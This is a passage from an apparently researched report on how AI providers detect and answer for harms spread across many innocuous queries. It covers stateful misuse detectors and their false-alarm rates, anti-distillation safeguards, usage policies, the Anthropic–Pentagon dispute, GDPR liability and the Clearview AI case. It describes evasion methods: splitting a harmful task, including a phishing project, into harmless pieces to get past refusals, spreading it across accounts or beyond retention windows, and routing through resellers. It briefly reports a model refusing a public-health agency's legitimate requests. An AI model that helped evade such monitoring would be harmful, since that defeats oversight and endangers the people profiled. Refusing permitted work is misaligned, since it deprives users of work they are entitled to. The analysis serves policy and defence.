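A detector whose flags are 95 percent correct in a balanced test can be wrong about nearly every account it flags in use, because harmful accounts are much rarer there. Magnet's test set was balanced, and its published percentages are consistent with 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios, of which it flagged 126 harmful ones and six harmless ones, a false alarm rate of about 3.6%. At the same rates, on the service with a million accounts, it would flag 75 of the 100 harmful accounts and about 35,700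 honest ones, so only about one flag in 480 would be right.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. Some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary accounts, and six false alarms are too few to give a reliable rate. A provider could also set a higher threshold, but it would have to cut false alarms almost 500-fold for half its flags to be right while still finding 75 harmful accounts. Judging sessions one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. The detector that did so in the same test appears to have raised three false alarms, so it would flag about 17,900 honest accounts while finding only 45 harmful ones.

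A detector this imprecise can still help a provider decide which accounts to examine. It narrows a million accounts to about 36,000, which more careful checks can narrow further. Those checks must use new evidence, because a second model that reads the same queries may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Real histories also contain more harmless material than many test histories do. Brown and colleagues found that false alarms rose significantly for every classifier they tried when harmful queries were a small share of a user's total. Liao and colleagues placed their test questions among 50,000 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Their model's top match for a test question came from the same project 95.7% of the time, so the unrelated queries caused few wrong matches. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking queries from other projects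 for each test question.

In the hardest version of the test, the search models that Liao and colleagues compared ranked a query from the same project first for only 51 to 62 percent of harmful questions, compared with 88 to 96 percent of benign ones. A wrong match can hurt an honest user, because the judge may treat unrelated questions as parts of one harmful plan. The researchers warn about this and present their system as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

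Stateful monitoring becomes much weaker when a provider cannot tell that several accounts serve the same user.

The methods also depend on knowing what to look for. Magnet can detect only attacks whose components an expert has already listed, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two attacks. A list for mass surveillance would be hard to write. It might include summaries of what named people have posted online, but newsrooms and marketing departments collect thousands of those. In the invented case, the provider never sees one component, the database of files.

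### Anthropic's defences against copying

Anthropic has reported much greater success against illicit distillation. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure refers to the amount of reasoning text distillers extracted from the model, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle.

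Only some of these methods involve recognising a pattern. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) that Anthropic restricted access to its models' reasoning. With two of its recent models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history they send back, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. These restrictions apply whether or not a customer is honest, so Anthropic doesn't have to identify the dishonest ones.

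Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. The company tightens usage limits on accounts with repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of an attack starting.

The 90 to 99% figure measures the combined effect of all this, not the share of distillers that Anthropic catches. It also cannot include data taken by distillers Anthropic has not recognised. Distillers can also continue copying without the full reasoning. In Anthropic's test, a model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a standard set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

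A false alarm rate just under 0.1% could still block nearly 1,000 of every million honest requests. Customers can probably tolerate this, because they lose one request and a small charge with each mistake. The same rate would be much harder to defend if every mistake closed an account. Wallstreetcn also reported that some developers had to update their software, and that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' traffic. That traffic ran to trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure use. The company pointed out that doing nothing would have been easier, since distillers are paying customers.

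### Why short projects are harder to spot

Copying a model takes many examples, which gives a provider plenty of evidence. Anthropic found repetitive prompts, as well as similarities between accounts that had nothing to do with what they asked. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. A monitor can treat each similarity as further evidence, and few honest customers would show all of them.

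A provider could not identify a harmful pattern from volume alone. Many businesses send millions of repetitive requests, and the hypothetical contractor's 40,000 summaries would look like ordinary office work. Distillation stands out because the repeated requests target the model's most valuable abilities, which is unusual, and the provider knows those abilities better than anyone. Anthropic also checked its suspicions by comparing the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's published product plans. If someone were compiling a secret file on a private citizen, the provider would have no public plans to compare with the traffic.

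Detecting distillation late can still help. Copiers keep what they have already collected, but blocking their traffic limits how much more they can collect. The earliest activity that OpenAI observed in the campaign against its models dates from the first week of July, so the operators had probably collected some material before OpenAI stopped them. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

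Many other harms happen much faster. In cases that Anthropic linked to suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, one intruder went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. Another went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that needed a day's traffic to flag the activity would have done so only after the data was stolen.

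The same cases show that a provider can't reliably tell from an account who is sending a query. Intruders stole the key to one organisation's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The account's history would have contained both the organisation's queries and the intruders', and closing the account would have cut off a victim. A sudden change in what the account was used for might have revealed the theft, but an honest company's use can also change when it starts a new project.

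Some projects involve only a handful of questions. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Hunters and hobbyists often ask such things. In the worked example, five independent queries would bring the odds to about even only if each were more than six times as likely to appear in a harmful project as in a benign one. A provider that gave questions about fireworks that much weight would investigate many people in early July, when such questions are common.

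### What a provider could have known

A provider that checks each query alone and then deletes it can never reach better odds than those in the table's second row, about 1 in 8,300. It can truthfully say that it did not know about the harmful project. A provider that kept and linked the same 51 queries would have had about even odds. The user did the same thing in both cases, so the difference in what the providers knew comes entirely from how they ran their systems.

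How long a provider keeps queries also matters. If a user spread the 51 queries over three months and the provider deleted each one after 30 days, it would hold only about 17 at once, and from those alone it would put the chance at about 1 in 450. A provider could do better by deleting the text and keeping only a running score or a list like Magnet's, which would also expose less of its customers' writing. But a reviewer would then have little to check before closing an account.

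If a provider's responsibility depended only on what it knew, the provider would have a reason to store less and monitor less. Asking what it could have known removes some of that advantage, but the answer also depends on why it kept so little. Some providers delete text at customers' request, under agreements not to keep data. Liao and colleagues point out that a system like theirs would need to store and search sensitive histories, which raises problems of consent, access and auditing. A searchable record of everything each customer has asked would be a detailed file on millions of people, and a government or a thief might want it for the same reasons that the agency wanted the contractor's files.

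A provider could have the records and still be unable to recognise the harm. The contractor's neutral summaries might look innocent even to someone who read all 40,000. If only one flag in 480 is right, a flag is a reason to look more closely but hardly proof, regardless of what a court might later count as knowledge.

Judging a provider fairly would therefore require knowing how many harmful accounts it finds, how many honest ones it flags and how long it keeps the records that connect them. Usually only the provider has these figures. Anthropic has given a false alarm rate for the classifier that protects its models' reasoning. A similar figure for surveillance would help a regulator decide whether the company could realistically have caught the contractor.

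## What do providers' usage policies do, and where do they stop?

A usage policy is the part of a provider's contract that says what customers may not do with its models. It can forbid work like the surveillance contractor's even where no law does. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

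### Surveillance and profiling

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Customers may not track people without their consent by monitoring their movements, online activities or associations. Tracking includes "analysis of previously collected data", so a customer can't avoid the rule by collecting the data before using the model. Customers also may not compile dossiers to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone, or build software for this kind of surveillance. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses of AI agents, such as monitoring people's online behaviour without telling them. Anthropic allows journalism, tracking with consent, and aggregated or anonymised analysis, unless the work serves a forbidden purpose.

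OpenAI forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. A customer who uses only public posts might argue that this rule doesn't apply, but OpenAI also bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits and inferring sensitive attributes about them. Google's policy has a single line against tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

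Anthropic may loosen its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence.

### Which rules cover a pattern of use?

Some of these rules already cover patterns of queries, because tracking a person or compiling a dossier takes more than one. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many people, posts or queries turn ordinary research into surveillance. Anthropic's rule on dossiers depends on the customer's purpose, which a provider can't tell from a request for a summary.

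Anthropic also prohibits customers from coordinating malicious activity across accounts, or opening many accounts to avoid detection or get round the model's safeguards. This would cover someone who spread a harmful project over 50 accounts to hide it, but not the contractor, who used one account and had no need to hide anything.

All three companies forbid customers from bypassing their safeguards, and a user who splits up a task because the model refused to do it whole has arguably broken that rule. The Iranian developer who divided his phishing project into ordinary web development jobs is a likely example. The contractor, however, divided its work because a million posts don't fit into one request.

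OpenAI wrote its most thorough rule about patterns of use to protect its own models. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to train a substitute for them, whether as training data, practice tasks, scores, rankings or corrections, or even to select other people's data. The ban also covers customers who do this work for someone else and never train a model themselves, and those who collect outputs for an innocent reason and later supply them for training.

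A profiling rule as broad as OpenAI's rule on training would forbid the contractor to supply summaries that someone else will turn into files, but OpenAI has no such rule. Anthropic comes closer. It bans building profiles from several sources to sell or disclose to third parties without the subjects' knowledge, but only when this furthers another prohibited use. OpenAI's rule on training may be so much stricter because distillation harms the provider itself.

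### Who answers for the end user?

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who use an app built on Claude and customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller. Customers who build agents are responsible for what those agents do. For decisions that seriously affect someone, such as those about credit, housing or employment, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation and remain responsible for the result.

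This last requirement directly addresses the accountability gap because it names a person in advance, but it covers only a fixed list of decisions and recommendations. A file on someone's opinions isn't a decision about them until somebody acts on it, and Anthropic excludes internal research and summaries that fall short of a final recommendation.

An app maker is better placed than the provider to know its own users, but it may not want to look for misuse. It earns money from their use, and it can lose its account if it reports that they have been breaking the rules. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools, but a tool that checks one message at a time can miss harm spread across several messages, whether the app maker or OpenAI runs it.

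In the invented case, the contractor probably breaks all three companies' policies. It monitors 20,000 people without their consent, and under OpenAI's rules it would also need approval to work for an intelligence or police agency. Yet none of its 40,000 queries shows a breach, because in each one the contractor asks only for short summaries of posts. If the provider found out, it could close the contractor's account, but the agency would keep its files. The agency submitted no inputs, so it isn't a user under Anthropic's definition. People who learn they are in the files can complain to the provider, but neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's entitles them to anything.

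### From detection to referral

To enforce a usage policy, a provider first has to detect violations. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan traffic to its Gemini models for violations, and staff review a project (the unit under which a customer sends requests to Google) when it "consistently" shows suspicious activity. This process takes some account of a project's history, but it leads to a staff review only if that history contains requests that look suspicious. OpenAI's warnings for repeated high-risk requests, described earlier, have the same limitation.

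After detecting a possible violation, Anthropic may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, suspend them, or close the account. It doesn't treat a blocked answer as proof of a violation, which protects honest customers whose work resembles misuse. OpenAI lets customers appeal. Under both policies, the provider may act but doesn't promise to, so an outsider harmed by weak enforcement can't point to a broken commitment.

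Closing accounts is the heaviest penalty a provider can impose by itself. OpenAI has closed the accounts of people apparently linked to Chinese government entities. Some of them seemed to be supporting large-scale monitoring of internet traffic, and others profiled individuals in depth.

The last step is to refer the case to someone with more power, such as the police. Both companies commit to reporting child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic also reports when a child may be in imminent danger. Neither company's usage policy includes a similar commitment for surveillance, intrusion or fraud. Anthropic voluntarily informed the authorities about the 2025 espionage campaign, as it often does in other cases.

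### Where enforcement stops

Banned users sometimes come back, although Anthropic forbids them to open a new account or use someone else's, and forbids other customers to give them access. To enforce these rules, the company has to recognise the person behind the new account. The operator who supplied Claude to virus researchers returned within days of being banned. A ban the next morning would also come too late to stop the contractor, whose whole job takes about eleven hours.

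**Resellers and cloud platforms hide the user.** Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. Since November, OpenAI has required companies to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. This should give OpenAI a list of legitimate intermediaries and make unapproved ones easier to shut down. But the usage policy doesn't require approved intermediaries to identify their customers to OpenAI, and the approval rule doesn't cover apps that only use a model for their features.

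**A contract does little to protect people who never signed it.** The provider could in principle sue the contractor for breach of contract, but it has little reason to, since the contractor paid for every query and did the provider no obvious damage. The 20,000 people have a reason to sue, but they can't sue for breach because they aren't parties to the contract.

**Some customers have negotiated agreements that stop the provider from keeping their text.** The provider can still block a bad request as it arrives, but it can't go back a week later to check whether 40,000 harmless requests were about the same people. Anthropic and AWS keep some customers' traffic for about 30 days. That is long enough to detect the contractor's job if somebody looks, but a patient user can spread the work over a year.

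Retaining queries for longer would help providers detect users who spread them over a long period, but it would reduce everyone else's privacy. Rewording the policies would help much less, because they already forbid the contractor's conduct and the provider doesn't know it is happening.

### Identity checks and vetted access

OpenAI's early rules required developers to submit each application for review. In October 2022 OpenAI let them launch without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications. It said it would instead monitor for violations, using automated and manual methods.

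Registration would have required the contractor to state a purpose. The contractor could have lied, but the lie would be useful evidence later. Today, it may never have to say anything about its client. Reviewing every application would be slow and expensive, though, because so many developers now use these models, and most of them have nothing to hide.

Providers' policies today describe vetting mainly for customers who want fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. A security tester whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filters could apply, for example. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

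These programmes don't catch someone who breaks a harmful project into harmless pieces, because such a user has no reason to apply. They may still help indirectly. If most professional security testers join, a long series of intrusion-related questions from an unverified account becomes stronger evidence of misuse, so the provider can suspect it after fewer queries. The programmes don't offer the same help with surveillance. Nobody needs special permission to have social media posts summarised, so honest marketing departments would have no reason to get verified.

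### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest public dispute over a usage policy concerns a limit the provider could not monitor. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and other uses forbidden to ordinary customers. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control.

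The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls Anthropic's restriction on the Pentagon's use of Claude "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the restriction. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not access the scores.

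In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave.

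On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he called its concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

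Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence. Formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

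OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He was writing about a direct rival on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each exclusion in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California case. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law meant to address sabotage by adversaries.

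Lin relied partly on the fact that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's technology during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as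 finding "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national-security risk.

According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they may seem to, because Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered but could build a limit into the next one. They differ on whether the department had good reason to fear that Anthropic would do so secretly, and on whether testing would reveal the limit.

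Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

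The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon wouldn't have to resume using Claude.

### "Lawful" and "mass"

Neither court had to decide whether the law should be the only limit on what the Pentagon does with a model. That question is hard because one side's standard applies to each act and the other's applies to the total. An official who reads 50 public posts by one person and summarizes them in a file has done nothing unusual. If the office does this for 20,000 people, most of us would call it mass surveillance, although the last file is no different from the first. Courts and lawyers usually ask whether a particular act was lawful, so a contract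 that permits all lawful uses permits each file, and it permits all 20,000 unless some law limits the total.

ACLU and CDT describe how the steps can add up. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, bought location data from smartphones in the United States, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Such data may come without names, but AI can match phones to names much faster than people can. Each step may be lawful under current rules on purchased data, but together they produce a record of where identifiable people go.

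The Pentagon answers that this is a matter for the public and its representatives, because voters can remove a government, Congress can change the law and judges can enforce it, while Anthropic is unelected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds a practical objection on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a military can't plan properly if it depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations.

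Some evidence supports the practical objection. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That could leave a commander waiting for a software company's approval during an attack. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, also had some requests refused in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice, but the incident shows that a provider's safeguards can accidentally interfere with legitimate government work.

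The democratic argument is strong where voters know what their government is doing. It's weaker for secret surveillance, because the people being watched can't object to a programme they have never heard of. It also works badly as a general rule for providers. The Chinese desk that compiled files on religious leaders may have broken no Chinese law, but few Americans would consider that a good enough reason for Anthropic to have served it.

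A supplier that declines a particular job isn't overruling the government as long as the government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said it could. But if every capable provider insisted on the same limit, they would in effect be setting national policy, and the Pentagon's complaint would be much stronger.

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI writes that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and not "a small group of private actors", but it also rules out support for mass domestic surveillance. It defines this partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so that part of the definition depends on what the law authorises. A programme with official approval and a few internal rules might fall outside it. Other parts are stricter, such as the ban on inferring people's sensitive traits and using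 them to disadvantage those people.

Anthropic's limit covered the total, but the company could not have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting it and would have had to rely on leaks or the Pentagon's word. OpenAI accepts that a provider may see little of what happens in highly sensitive settings. It wants government oversight officials to have enough access to supervise high-risk uses, with audit logs and automated misuse detection where the risk justifies them. Those officials could check individual queries and count the files, but they would work for the same government that wanted the files.

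## How does privacy law assign responsibility for a profile built query by query?

The 20,000 people in the contractor's files can't enforce a usage policy, but in Europe they have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whose personal data an organisation handles, whether or not they have a contract with it. The GDPR has applied throughout the European Union since 2018, and Britain kept a nearly identical version, the UK GDPR, when it left. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Americans who object to a government profile often have to rely on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

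### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including what that person has published. The law assigns duties according to who decides why and how the data is processed. A controller makes those decisions, alone or jointly with others, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller needs a legal basis for the processing and must tell people what it is doing, answer their requests and delete the data in time. A processor mainly has to follow instructions, keep the data secure and get permission before it brings in subcontractors. It must also warn the controller if an instruction seems unlawful.

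Whether a party is a controller or a processor depends more on what it does than on what the contract calls it. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In Wirtschaftsakademie (C-210/16, 2018), a German training company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook put cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. Although the company received no personal data, the court held that it was a joint controller with Facebook because it had set up the page and chosen criteria for the statistics. The court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

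A year later, in Fashion ID (C-40/17), the court limited joint responsibility. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection and transmission of the data, from which both benefited commercially. But the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that.

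After Wirtschaftsakademie, a provider can't escape responsibility just because it never saw the contractor's files. It has a better argument under Fashion ID, that answering queries is one stage and assembling the answers is another. The GDPR defines processing as an operation "or set of operations", so a regulator could treat the 40,000 queries and the database as a single project or divide them into stages. If the regulator divides them, the provider is responsible only for the stages it helped to shape, and it had no part in deciding to build the files.

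### Rules that apply to the whole project

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, interests or movements. A one-sentence summary of a post hardly evaluates anyone, but the contractor's whole system probably does, since it turns each person's posts into a file on them.

Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified and legitimate purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. It is most useful against reuse, for example if the agency later passed the files to the tax office. It is less useful against the contractor's original project, because the contractor collected the posts for surveillance from the start, and the question is then whether surveillance was a legitimate purpose.

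The impact assessment comes closest to a rule on aggregate harm. A controller must carry one out before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The GDPR's examples include extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people, and large-scale use of sensitive data such as political opinions or religious beliefs. The assessment covers the planned work as a whole, so the controller has to consider all 20,000 files before sending the first query. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the regulator.

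However, this duty falls on the organisation that wants the files, and a processor only has to help. The GDPR also sets no limit on how much a series of queries may reveal about someone in total, unlike the privacy budgets used for statistical databases.

### Who is who in the surveillance example?

The agency is a controller because it chose whom to profile and why, even though it never opened an account with the provider. The contractor is a processor as long as it follows the agency's instructions, but it becomes a controller if it sells the summaries to a second client.

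The agency should normally tell the 20,000 people about the files, and the contractor should help it do so. A surveillance project can't stay secret if they do this. But the agency may be exempt. If it is a police force in the EU, a separate law applies, the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows more secrecy. If it is an intelligence service working on national security, EU data protection law doesn't cover that work.

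The provider is probably a processor when it answers the queries. Large providers' contracts with business customers usually describe them this way, and the description is plausible because the customer decides whose data to send, what to ask and what to do with the answers. The provider picks the model and the servers, but a processor may choose technical means like these. A cloud platform between the customer and the provider is usually another processor.

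This limits what victims can recover. Under the GDPR, a processor owes damages only if it broke a duty that applies specifically to processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. A provider that summarised the posts accurately and kept them secure has done neither. Its duty to warn about unlawful instructions doesn't help the victims much either. The warning would go to the people who gave the instructions, and a request for one-sentence summaries would give the provider no reason to send one.

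The provider becomes a controller if it trains its next model on the contractor's queries or scans them to enforce its usage policy, because both serve the provider's own purposes. It then owes duties to the 20,000 people whose posts are in its records, including the duty to have a legal basis for keeping those posts. But by the reasoning of Fashion ID, it is responsible as a controller only for the training or the scanning, not for a file that a customer builds.

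### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a service that lets clients build profiles of people, and the clients decide whom to look up. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how the service works. Clearview's software copies pictures of faces from public websites, along with details such as the web address and the name of a social media profile. By October 2022 Clearview had more than 20 billion images and was adding about 75 million a day. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and stores similar faces close together. A client, typically a police force or a contractor, uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 similar faces with links to their sources. The client then decides whether any of them belong to the person in the photograph.

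In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company about £7.5 million for collecting pictures of UK residents in this way, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The ICO also issued an enforcement notice. Clearview had no office in Britain, and its only UK clients had run 721 searches during a trial in 2019 and 2020. It appealed, arguing that British law did not apply to it.

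The GDPR applies to an organisation outside its territory if the organisation's processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people within that territory. Clearview argued that this covers only whoever does the monitoring, but a lower court, the First-tier Tribunal, disagreed in 2023. It found that Clearview's clients were monitoring people, and that Clearview's work was connected closely enough to that monitoring for the law to apply. The judges pointed out that a company could otherwise avoid the law by leaving the monitoring to a separate legal entity.

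The First-tier Tribunal still ruled in Clearview's favour, because its clients did law enforcement and national security work for foreign states. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that part. It also went further on monitoring and held that Clearview itself monitors people. The judges accepted a comparison with a hotel that films its lobby. The hotel monitors its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Clearview similarly collects and sorts pictures so that clients can use them later.

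Clearview's barrister argued that nobody at the company can "see" the data and that Clearview sorts faces rather than behaviour. The judges answered that monitoring does not require a human watcher, and that anyone who wants to monitor people would sort the material by person. One man's results showed him with a child, smoking, performing a song, carrying a handgun and in police mugshots. Clearview had gathered all of this before any client asked about him.

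### What the ruling could mean for AI providers

The contractor's database closely fits the tribunal's description of monitoring. It stores records of people's behaviour, organised by author, for later use, and it doesn't matter that each sentence is dull. The provider is less like Clearview because it keeps no collection organised by the people in the posts. Its model also serves many purposes, whereas Clearview's database exists only for its clients' searches.

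Even so, the contractor's queries all serve one monitoring project, and the provider processes personal data to answer them. Official European guidance, which the tribunal followed, gives the example of an American company that maintains an app for a Canadian developer. If the app monitors people in the EU, the GDPR applies to the American company too, although it is only a processor. An AI provider outside Europe could be in the same position. That would mean only that the GDPR applies to the provider, not that the provider has broken it. Large American providers with European subsidiaries are often covered anyway.

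The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview and its clients jointly control each search, partly because Clearview's terms allow searches only for purposes it approves, such as law enforcement. This finding could matter more, because an AI provider's usage policy also restricts what customers may do. A provider might therefore look more like a controller the more carefully it bans surveillance.

A rule that punished providers for writing careful policies would be a poor one, and Clearview differs from an AI provider in two ways. It limits its service to one kind of work, while an AI provider permits almost everything and lists exceptions. Clearview also supplies the personal data, whereas the contractor brought its own. The finding is weak authority in any case, because First-tier Tribunal decisions don't bind other courts and the Upper Tribunal set this one aside, though it kept most of the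 findings of fact.

Some of Clearview's clients were private contractors to foreign governments, and Clearview argued that British law could not reach these contractors either. The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview had to prove this and hadn't. The judges wanted evidence that the contractors were exercising a state's authority, not just helping with law enforcement or national security. A company that builds files for a government therefore can't simply claim the government's immunity.

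This matters because both sides agreed that the state clients were beyond the regulator's reach. Privacy International, a campaign group, took part in the case on the regulator's side. In *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, it warns of an "untenable legal gap" if the company were exempt because it serves a state, while the state escaped oversight because it relies on a company. The warning is sound despite that involvement, since the Law Enforcement Directive covers police forces and other competent authorities, and Clearview is neither.

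### The appeal

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. Drawing on Privacy International's written argument, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. According to Privacy International, Clearview loses the whole appeal if the answer to the first is yes. Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

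No judgment had been reported by early December. The second question matters most for AI providers. If a vendor's duties can depend on its clients' monitoring, a provider can't avoid the GDPR merely by leaving its customers to assemble the profile. If the court answers only the first question, that point may remain unsettled, because few AI providers collect faces or posts for their clients to search.

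Even if the regulator won, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law, more than four years after the fine. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview, and in 2023 France added a penalty because the company had not complied. If regulators find it this hard to hold a named company to account for a business it advertises, they will find it even harder with a discreet contractor.

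### The mosaic theory

American constitutional law has addressed aggregation in the context of police tracking. Police may generally watch a person on a public street without a warrant. Under the "mosaic theory", many such observations can add up to a search even if none would be a search alone, because together they reveal far more than they do separately.

The theory became prominent with United States v. Jones, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Police had used a GPS tracker to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. The majority held that this was a search because the police had physically attached the device to private property. But five justices, in two opinions, were willing to consider how long the tracking lasted. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought short tracking on public roads was acceptable but four weeks was too long for most crimes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried about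 what the government could learn by collecting a person's movements in bulk.

Carpenter v. United States (2018) concerned phone companies' records of which masts a phone had used. The court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

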